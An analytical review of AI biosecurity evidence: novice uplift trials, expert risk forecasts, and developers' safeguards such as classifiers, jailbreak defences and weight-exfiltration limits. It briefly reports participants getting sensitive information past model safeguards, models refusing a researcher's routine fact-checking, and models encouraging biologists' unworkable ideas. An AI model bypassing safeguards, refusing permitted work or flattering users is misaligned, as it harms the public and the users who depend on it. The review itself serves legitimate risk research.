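Zhang and colleagues place the burden of proof on developers and governments, who they write must either show that released models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or introduce much stronger safeguards. Ho and Berg take a similar view of Claude Opus 4. They do not think the existing tests provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they consider Anthropic largely justified in adding protections to the model because nobody could rule out that possibility.

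A developer could hardly ever meet this standard. Proving that a model gives no meaningful help would take large laboratory trials, probably for every major release. In practice, the standard amounts to a rule that capable models should have strong safeguards unless someone produces unusually good evidence that they don't need them.

The size of the possible harm is a reason to accept such a rule. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and also helped them plan an attack, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% without further protections. That increase means about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. If a particular model had only a 5% chance of having this effect, the expected toll would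 still be 600 deaths a year.

That calculation's inputs are too uncertain to set a budget for safeguards. Righetti relies heavily on subjective judgement, and his 90% range for the higher probability runs from 0.15% to 13%. But the calculation shows that a precaution can be worthwhile even if the danger it guards against is probably not real. If safeguards are cheap and seldom obstruct legitimate research, requiring extraordinary evidence before adopting them seems a poor policy. The case is weaker for restrictions that would stop many scientists from using a model at all.

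Some precautions make sense whichever paper is right. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts at its discussions on AI and biology lacked credible baselines for measuring uplift, yet many were confident that the risk could already be meaningfully reduced. They favored several layers of defence, including safeguards on models, checks on DNA orders and preparation for outbreaks. The DNA checks and outbreak preparation would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

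## Trials that gave novices access to released models

Neither 2025 review had good measurements of how much released models help novices. Brent and McKelvey had put questions to the models themselves, and Peppin and colleagues found only four studies with human participants. In February 2026, two research groups published much more thorough comparisons between novices with released models and novices with only the internet.

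The two studies' results seem to conflict. In one, novices with models scored 28% on written virology questions, compared with 5% for those without. In the other, a laboratory study, 5.2% of novices with models completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Both studies used models from around the first half of 2025, so better models in one study can't explain the difference.

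### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, mostly from fields such as literature, psychology and film, answered questions from knowledge benchmarks over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so they served as their own controls. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. They did the long coding and design tasks, usually one each, either with or without models.

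Participants with models could switch freely between o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of their messages. Once an hour, they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a long report. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. Participants without models could search the web, but with AI summaries turned off.

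Participants had up to 90 minutes for a single question on the Virology Capabilities Test and up to 13 hours for a virology design exercise. Every 30 minutes they recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it. They could stop early if they were no longer making progress.

| Test | Time limit | Internet only | With models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
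| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long design exercise in virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Novices did better with models on seven of the eight benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues say that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For example, raising accuracy from 5% to 18% multiplies the odds by about 4.2 but accuracy by only 3.6. The effect is still large, even at the lower end of the interval.

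The fivefold gap on the Virology Capabilities Test exists partly because SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. Novices scored 5.1% without models, little better than blind guessing. A model would probably help novices less on ordinary, unfiltered virology questions.

The comparison with the experts also has limits, and it is safer to say that novices with models did about as well as the virologists than that they did better. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The study used 60 questions from the virology test, with two participants per question. If half of the answers came from people with models, the margin of error on their 27.7% score is about 11 percentage points either way. The experts' 22.2% is well within that range, but the 5.1% scored by novices without models is not.

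All of those answers also came from ten people, most of them paid staff working in person. The study's participants were beginners in biology, but some had experience testing language models or writing prompts.

The long design exercise was the only benchmark where models made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, much of the benefit on the other tests came from finding and digesting the literature. But the result of the design exercise is not very reliable, because only about 15 people took part and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of their instructions.

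Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This figure comes from language models' labels of the participants' written comments, and it counts everyone who didn't mention a struggle as having had little difficulty. The labels look unreliable because they record a refusal by a model for 22% of participants in the condition without models, where there should have been no model to refuse, compared with 25% in the condition with models.

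### Why novices scored lower than the models they used

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares the novices' 28% on the virology test with scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone. This overstates the gap, because the novices had older models. On the full test, o3 scored 43.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, so a fairer estimate is that novices scored 10 to 16 points below the models they were using. The newspaper's range is also higher than SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 (52.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 54%), and may come from different settings or a subset of the questions.

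The shortfall is still surprising, because a novice who pasted every question into o3 and copied out the answer could have expected about 44%. Suppose that novices instead kept o3's answer on some questions and relied on their own judgement on the rest, where they were right only 5.1% of the time. They would reach their actual score if they kept o3's answer on about 58% of the questions:

0.58 × 43.8% + 0.42 × 5.1% ≈ 28%

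This is a simplification, since participants used several models and rarely worked entirely alone. But it shows how a person can lower a model's score while acting sensibly. About 83% of participants with models tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed doubt over which model to believe. Checking helps a virologist, who can recognise a mistake, but a novice may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On a test with all-or-nothing marking, one such change loses the mark. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

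Models alone also outscored novices with models on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (49.2% to 25.3%) and LAB-Bench (60.5% to 42.2%). On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with models matched the average model.

Novices clearly outscored the models only on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions from many fields. They scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that people contribute more on open-ended problems. That seems premature, because a few participants had found the full questions online, and the researchers ended this part of the study early. The study used only 18 of these questions, and five correct answers would give a score of 27.8%.

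A model's score is therefore a poor estimate of what a novice will achieve with it. A developer who assumed that any customer could match o3's 43.8% by using it would overestimate the help these novices got. But the gap came from how people used the models, and they could learn to use them better, so 28% may not be a limit.

Copying the model's answer is a good strategy only when someone else has written the question. Someone working alone in a laboratory has to notice the problem and describe it before a model can help.

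### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices under those conditions. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Earlier laboratory trials had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. This one had 153 participants, each of whom could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) between June and August 2025.

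Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. About 81% were undergraduates, and half were studying biology or a related science. They averaged about 115 on a test of nonverbal reasoning, compared with 100 for the general population.

All participants had safety training and a four-hour course in using language models. Then 77 were randomly assigned to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and, after its release in August, GPT-5. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous output, so refusals were less likely to hide the models' abilities than in RAND's 2024 exercise.

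The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they modeled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used only harmless material and kept the tasks separate, so that no participant made anything dangerous.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included many useless ones. They could try as often as they liked, but they could not ask another person for help, study the subject at home or post questions online. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

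Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered its primary endpoint, the comparison that would decide the main result. Choosing it in advance stops researchers from searching through many results for one that looks impressive. The endpoint was the share of people who completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four people with access to models completed all three, as did five without.

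| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.3 |
| Growing cells | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.8 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.8 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.7 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.6 |
| **All three core tasks** | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.8 |

The group with access to models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Most of the counts for individual tasks, and all of the odds ratios, were calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

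The clearest gain was in growing cells, where people with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately but did not correct for this. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which this result does not meet.

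### What nine completions can show

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, four with models and five without, so the main result depends on very few people. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have led six to five. Fourteen people in that group produced the virus and twelve assembled the DNA, so a small chance difference in who succeeded at which task could have reversed the order.

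The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, the success rate with a model could be anywhere from about 1.6% to about 17%. Even if ten people with models had finished, twice as many as finished without them, the p-value would have been about 0.14, which is not statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish the tasks: 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. In a survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because the tasks were much harder than expected, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

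The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which assumes that the effects on different tasks are related and allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to an AI model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less trust than the primary endpoint.

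If the assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that models help at all. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was slightly lower, at 1.3 times.

These figures make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 made novices several times more likely to succeed in the laboratory. The most likely explanation of the data is that the models gave a moderate benefit.

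The partial results also suggest a benefit. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 steps, all but the final step of assembling DNA. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

Some of those people might have finished with more time. But if they had stopped at a step where a model couldn't help, extra weeks would have changed little. The trial's results don't show which is the case.

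Luca Righetti, a senior member of the research team, told Hindustan Times that people should not dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded. More than half of the successful novices had no access to a model, so their success is better evidence of what beginners can do with a well-equipped laboratory and the internet than of what models add. The novices also had to complete only separate tasks with harmless materials, and doing the same work as one continuous project would have been harder.

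### How plausible wrong answers misled people

Participants had to choose the right pieces and materials before they could assemble the DNA. People with models made their first request sooner than people without, but they were no quicker to make a correct one. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended unsuitable materials. Joe Torres, another senior member of the team, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

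A novice is unlikely to notice such a mistake, because an incorrect DNA sequence looks much like a correct one. The error may become obvious only after days of work, and even then the novice may blame their own technique. Ouagrham-Gormley told the newspaper that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

Models helped more with growing cells, and gave participants usable step-by-step instructions. Cell culture is a routine procedure with many published descriptions, and people can see fairly soon whether the cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it without a model.

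Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to explain in text. Participants with model access could upload photographs of their work and ask about them, but 40% never did.

Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without access became more convinced that they would have. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so disappointment with the models seems to explain the first group's change in opinion better than the difficulty of the work does.

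The data are too uncertain to show whether using a model more made a difference, although Hindustan Times reports that heavy users did no better than light users. Heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success in growing cells, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. Heavy users may also have been the people who were struggling most.

Participants' ability mattered at least as clearly as access to a model. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test was associated with 1.9 times the odds of growing cells successfully, compared with 1.8 times for having a model.

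Some of the models' mistakes might have been avoidable. Claude Sonnet 4, which participants could use, averaged 0.96 out of 1 on ABC-Bench's fragment design task, where it worked as an agent with software tools. That task differed from the laboratory one but also required exact work with DNA sequences. A model may perform much worse when a novice types questions into a chat window than when it has good tools.

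### From test scores to practical help

In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Stephen Turner (2026) introduces his review of hundreds of papers, which is mostly about what biosecurity tests of AI models measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years. His review, a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, covers benchmarks, trials with people, checks on DNA orders and developers' safety policies.

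The two trials measure part of the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well novices perform with its help. On the virology test, o3 alone scored about twice as high as the experts, while novices using o3 and similar models scored about the same as the experts. In the laboratory, models of the same generation gave novices a modest advantage at best.

The difference between the trials is too large for chance alone to explain. Models multiplied novices' odds of success by about four on the computer-based tests, but by between 0.8 and 1.8 on the laboratory tasks. Odds ratios are the fairer measure because success rates without a model varied so much. For example, 55% of novices could grow cells without a model, so that rate could not have doubled.

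The contrast is clearest in work with DNA. On ABC-Bench's fragment design task, novices with models scored 77.8% and those without scored 16.7%. In the laboratory, people with models were slightly less likely than those without to assemble the DNA correctly. The computer task ended when the participant submitted a design, but laboratory participants also had to order the right materials, carry out the reaction, grow bacteria and check the product, and a mistake at any point could ruin the result.

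The tasks also differed in length. A question on the virology test took at most 90 minutes, and a wrong answer did not affect the next question. The core laboratory tasks took weeks, and success required getting all of them right. A model that scores 44% on a test where experts score 22% is impressive, but it is an unreliable guide to a long series of decisions if the user can't tell which answers are wrong.

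The participants also differed. Some people in Zhang and colleagues' study had experience with language models, while those in the laboratory had a four-hour course in addition to what they already knew. A trial that gave the same people both kinds of task would show how much this difference mattered.

Both studies found that models help people find and understand information. In the laboratory, people with models started more tasks and got further through them. In the computer exercises, models gave people a large advantage except in the one where everyone already had the key paper. These results support Brent and McKelvey's view that models can explain much of laboratory work, and Ouagrham-Gormley's view that an explanation often isn't enough.

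### Skilled users, newer models and longer projects

Neither study tested people with laboratory experience, who may benefit more than beginners because they can ask precise questions, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might have a better chance of getting real help. Torres said researchers still lack good data on whether models most help experienced biologists or people who are especially good at using AI.

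In an Anthropic test without lab work, biologists with PhD-level training worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments with the company's Mythos and Opus models than with the internet alone, according to Hindustan Times. But every protocol still contained critical errors that would have made it fail. The models also tended to encourage the biologists' unworkable ideas instead of suggesting alternatives. The biologists' expertise evidently did not protect them from all of the models' mistakes, although an experienced scientist might have caught more of them once lab work began.

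Both studies also used models that their developers have since replaced. In the six months it took Active Site to publish its results, developers released four new frontier models with better biological abilities. Torres said that these seemed less likely to invent plausible but incorrect DNA sequences, the mistake that had held back many of his participants. A separate Hindustan Times article reports that in August 2026, Anthropic said its Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Better answers would not improve a novice's manual lab skills, but they could remove one of the main causes of failure in the trial.

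Newer models may also refuse more often. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, and he finished checking by hand. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that some released models may not give the easy access that Zhang and colleagues found with 2025 models.

Real projects would be longer and less convenient than either study. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or finish a whole project alone. But a determined group could work for more than eight weeks, ask other people for help and study in the evenings. Some of these differences would make a real project harder and others would make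 it easier, and nobody has measured which matter more.

No published trial has tested whether AI helps people work with viruses or bacteria that cause disease, or sustain production long enough to make a weapon. Some of that research would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Transformer notes that most evaluations test how well a model can guide someone through designing and producing a pathogen. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the outlet that researchers understand the operational side of an attack somewhat less well.

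Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026. Hindustan Times points out that models will probably have improved again by the time the results come out.

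## Forecasts that tied epidemic risk to the virology test

Estimates of how much a model changes the chance of an epidemic rely on judgement, because no experiment can measure it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* is the largest survey on the subject, according to its organisers. The median expert thought that the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic would be five times higher if a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected a model to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already reached it when the institute published the survey.

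### What the panel predicted

The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, whom it invited for their unusually good record in geopolitical forecasting. According to TIME, it did so between December 2024 and February 2025, before SecureBio had published any scores from the test. About 59% of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Some of the experts had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and may therefore worry about AI more than most biologists do, but the superforecasters gave similar answers.

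Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They gave one estimate with no assumption about AI and others that assumed models had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026. The institute tried thirteen such assumptions. It also asked how much safeguards would help if AI had enabled many non-experts to make influenza virus.

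| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| A model matches a top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

An annual risk of 0.3% is about one in 330, and 1.5% is about one in 67. If each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, the higher risk adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

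The 0.4% estimate assumes protections against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and a law requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%. In the institute's own summary, the 0.4% applies to the influenza scenario, so the estimate doesn't show how much safeguards would help if a model had only matched the virologists on a written test. TIME and the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* both place the 0.4% alongside the 1.5%, which makes it look as though safeguards would bring the risk down from 1.5%.

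The institute also says the protections for models include a requirement that developers keep the weights of frontier models private. In 2026, however, models with published weights score more than twice as high as the experts on the text-only virology questions in the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

### Five teams of virologists

The survey result gave the researchers a reason to find out how close models were to matching a team. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* describes a $37,000 grant that the foundation recommended in March 2025 for a study of how groups of experts perform on the test. Five teams of virologists took part, and the researchers compared the models with the highest-scoring team. The institute's summary doesn't give the size of the teams or the number of questions they answered.

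Teams should do better than the individual virologists in SecureBio's original comparison, who, as Zhang et al. note, could not ask colleagues for help. The official answers are a consensus, so people who can discuss a question are more likely to arrive at them. The team comparison partly addresses the complaint that scientists taking the original test lacked the help they would normally have.

Using the best of five teams also favors the humans. Suppose, for illustration, that five equally good teams each had a 40% chance of getting any question right. If each answered 50 different questions, luck alone would raise the highest score to about 48% on average. A model would then have to beat a typical team by about eight points to match the winner.

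The institute reports that o3 matched the top team. Since o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, the top team probably scored no higher than that, if the questions it answered were of typical difficulty. But Hindustan Times describes newer models that scored 55% to 61% as level with teams of top virologists. If those teams scored that high, o3 could have matched them only by doing unusually well on the questions they answered. This uncertainty matters less for later models, because the best of them have scored about 61% on the whole test.

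The institute thinks that models have probably met another of its conditions too, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

### Whether the risk is now 1.5%

TIME concluded that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier, and there is a good argument for this. If a forecaster puts the risk at 1.5% in a world where a model matches the virologists, and then learns only that a model has matched them, then to be consistent, she must raise her estimate to 1.5%.

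She can't defend 0.3% by saying that it was her baseline, because the baseline already took into account that a model might or might not meet the condition:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Here, p is the probability she gave to a model meeting the condition in time, and r is the risk if none did. If p was 10%, r was about 0.17%. Her p can't have been above 20%, because the first term alone would then exceed 0.3%. A low p fits the panel's belief that models wouldn't meet the condition until after 2030. The published medians may come from different people, so they don't have to fit the formula exactly. The formula still shows why the baseline is out of date once a model has met the condition.

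The argument's weakness is the word "only". A driving instructor might predict that any pupil who gets full marks on the theory test by Friday will probably pass the road test, because he assumes that such a keen pupil has also been practising. If he learns that the pupil has never sat in a car, his prediction no longer applies.

The forecasters may have made a similar assumption. In early 2025, they thought it unlikely that a model would match a top team within about a year. They may have imagined that such rapid progress would bring other abilities, such as reliable help for people in a laboratory. If so, part of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% came from those other abilities, and a high test score without them would justify a smaller increase.

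### How much the estimates can bear

The experts forecast a higher epidemic risk if a model does well on a written test (1.5%) than if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus (1.25%). This is odd, because a high test score is worrying mainly as a sign that a model could help people do things like that. Perhaps the experts thought a model with such a score would also help trained scientists, or help with other viruses. I suspect many of them only sensed that either development would make the risk several times higher, and could not distinguish 1.25% from 1.5%.

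Events will not show which figure was right. The chance of no such epidemic in 2028 is 99.7% if the risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%, so a year without one would barely help us choose between them. Even 50 such years in a row would be unsurprising at an annual risk of 0.3% (an 86% chance) and quite possible at 1.5% (47%).

The test is also only a proxy for what people could do, and ability is only part of the risk. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* (Olvera), biosecurity practitioners explain that attackers have little reason to choose a virus, since they can neither aim it nor control when it spreads. AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so it may not make biological weapons more attractive by comparison. These are good reasons to doubt that attempts would rise in line with ability, but they are less reassuring about the few people who want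 uncontrolled harm.

Righetti explicitly estimates how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many would try, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic. In his scenario, AI increases the number of capable people about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual risk of an epidemic from a lone attacker rises only sevenfold, partly because he expects most of the newly capable people to be less likely to try than biologists with laboratory doctorates.

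Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's estimates and found a similar pattern, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute helped run that review, so it isn't entirely independent support for the institute's own survey. Righetti's scenario also sets a much more practical condition than a test score, since a randomised trial would have to show that AI enables more science graduates to do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no such gain, but it used different tasks and was too small to rule one out.

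### Asking again after the laboratory trial

The institute told TIME that it planned to question the same experts again. A later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, used a different panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. It mainly tested whether they could predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial, and whether those results would change their view of the risk.

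This panel also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the baseline in the earlier survey.

That figure is surprising if people had accepted the argument for 1.5%. The institute heard about the trial only in August 2025, so the panel answered months after SecureBio had announced that o3 outperformed most virologists. The alternative threshold of $1 trillion should, if anything, have made the estimate higher. Some participants may not have known about the test results, and because this was a different panel, its answers can't show how the original experts would have changed their minds. Still, the figure suggests that well-informed people did not generally think the test result meant a fivefold increase in risk.

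The panel's estimates varied widely around the median. A quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

Most participants greatly overestimated how much models would help novices. The median virologist predicted that 40% of novices with models would complete the core laboratory tasks, and the median superforecaster predicted 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. Virologists also greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with only the internet, so overestimating AI doesn't fully explain their error.

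Three months later, 65 of the 77 participants answered again, now knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small given how wrong the panel had been about the novices, which suggests that it attributed much of the risk to other sources.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes from the earlier survey that even experts consistently underestimate the pace of AI progress in their own fields. The later survey complicates that conclusion because forecasters underestimated how soon models would match experts on a written test but overestimated how much mid-2025 models would help novices in the laboratory. Someone who corrected only the timing error would overestimate the risk.

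Parry and colleagues also asked how the panel would respond if someone repeated the trial with newer models and got different results.

| Imagined result of a repeated trial | Median estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% of novices complete the core tasks | 0.3% |
| 25% complete them with models, compared with 5% without | 0.7% |
| 50% complete them | 1.3% |

The last figure is close to the 1.25% that the earlier panel gave for AI enabling half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The questions were different, but both panels seem to have had similar views about how widespread laboratory skill would affect the risk. It is doubtful that a high test score means AI would give people that skill, and the trial gives a reason to think it less likely, so the test result doesn't justify quoting 1.5% as the present risk.

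The case for a lower figure depends partly on flaws in models that developers have since replaced. SecureBio and RAND later examined the trial's transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire.

After seeing the trial's results, the panel still expected slow progress. The median forecast was that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. The earlier panel badly misjudged the pace of progress on the virology test, so these forecasts are a weak basis for assuming the risk will stay near 0.2%.

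## How AI developers responded

The team behind the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) sent its results to the major AI companies months before publication, according to Chow's April 2025 TIME article, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Chow that any company without good safeguards within six months would be reckless. Within about four months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all described stronger biology safeguards.

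Nearly all of these steps applied to new models. The companies' documents don't describe any company withdrawing a released model or raising its risk rating because of a later biology test.

Companies can block dangerous requests and answers with classifiers or filters, which they can add without retraining the model. In principle, they can protect old models this way as well as new ones.

### xAI: filters for Grok

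xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the first to name the virology test in a safety policy. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February of that year, lists the VCT as a possible benchmark and gives 15% as an example of a threshold, next to the virologists' average of 22.1%. That would have been a strict limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 26.9% in its original June 2024 version, as Chow reports. But 15% was only an example, and xAI planned to choose its benchmarks and thresholds later.

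Accounts of what xAI did next differ. The Center for AI Safety wrote that xAI had added new safeguards to its systems as a result of the virology paper. If so, xAI may have changed a model that people were already using. Chow described only a pledge to protect future versions of Grok, xAI's model, and quoted the company as saying it would "potentially utilize" certain measures.

xAI released its next major model, Grok 4, in July without publishing any safety tests, as Fortune (2025) reported at the time. The company had committed itself at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclosing its models' capabilities and risk assessments.

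xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, finally gave results. With safeguards off, Grok 4 scored 60% on the text-only virology questions in the version for businesses and 71% in the consumer version. xAI called biology its area of highest concern. It said it had put filters on all its products to block detailed help with the critical steps towards a biological weapon. The card doesn't give the date on which the filters went live, so Grok 4 may or may not have spent its first weeks without them.

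Of the four companies, xAI gave outside tests the most credit. All three biology benchmarks in the card came from other researchers, and xAI cited Brent and McKelvey for the claim that frontier models significantly lower the barrier to making biological weapons. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published the same day, xAI also accepts that advanced models without safeguards could do this.

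Grok 4's model card gives less evidence that the safeguards work. On xAI's own set of harmful requests, Grok 4 answered at most 1%, even when testers used jailbreaks. But those requests showed clear criminal intent, and a person who asks why an experiment failed may show none. Only the filters could be expected to catch such questions, and the card does not report separate results for the filters.

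xAI kept the filters on every product for its next model, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) adds that the company trained them on a mixture of artificial and real conversations and used Grok itself to attack them.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from 2026, describes filters on "some deployment surfaces" instead of all of them. The model refused every dangerous biology request in one internal set, up from 97.9% for Grok 4.5, but the card doesn't specify which products have the extra filters.

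Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the VCT in xAI's own tests. xAI nevertheless placed it below the thresholds in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) and judged that it would give an already trained person only limited practical help. The model card's biology section doesn't give a number for the threshold. If the threshold is a score on this test, it must be more than three times the virologists' average, whereas the example in the 2025 draft was below that average. The modest results of the laboratory trial with novices might justify the change, but xAI doesn't give a reason in that section.

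### Anthropic: stronger protections for Claude Opus 4

By the time Chow's article appeared, Anthropic had included its virology results in recent system cards but had not proposed specific safeguards in response. A month later, it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stronger set of protections in its policy.

Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 although it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy requires such protections if the company can't show that a model is far enough below a capability threshold, and also lets it apply a higher standard than it is sure it needs. Anthropic said it also wanted to test and improve the protections before they became essential.

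Anthropic had judged that its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not need AI Safety Level 3 protections, but it had warned that a model in the near future might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing for such a model.

The decision drew on Anthropic's own tests and outside ones. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers a planning trial with people, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, SecureBio's virology questions and parts of LAB-Bench, among other tests. The planning trial came closest to measuring uplift. Anthropic later described the decision as a precaution prompted by its models' improving results.

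Anthropic's protections against misuse are meant to stop people from getting help with long projects that lead to a weapon, without trying to block every isolated fact. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most dangerous questions and so let an attacker extract one detailed answer after another.

Anthropic runs classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, though it exempts some users from the real-time blocking. It also runs more powerful classifiers on conversations afterwards to find jailbreaks that the first ones missed. When it learns of a new jailbreak, the company can generate similar ones and train a new classifier on them. It also pays outsiders who find weaknesses.

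The remaining protections guard the model's weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people must approve access to the weights.

Another control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. A hypothetical one-terabyte set of model weights would take a thief about 28 hours to copy at 10 megabytes per second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte per second. The slower rate would give the security team much longer to notice.

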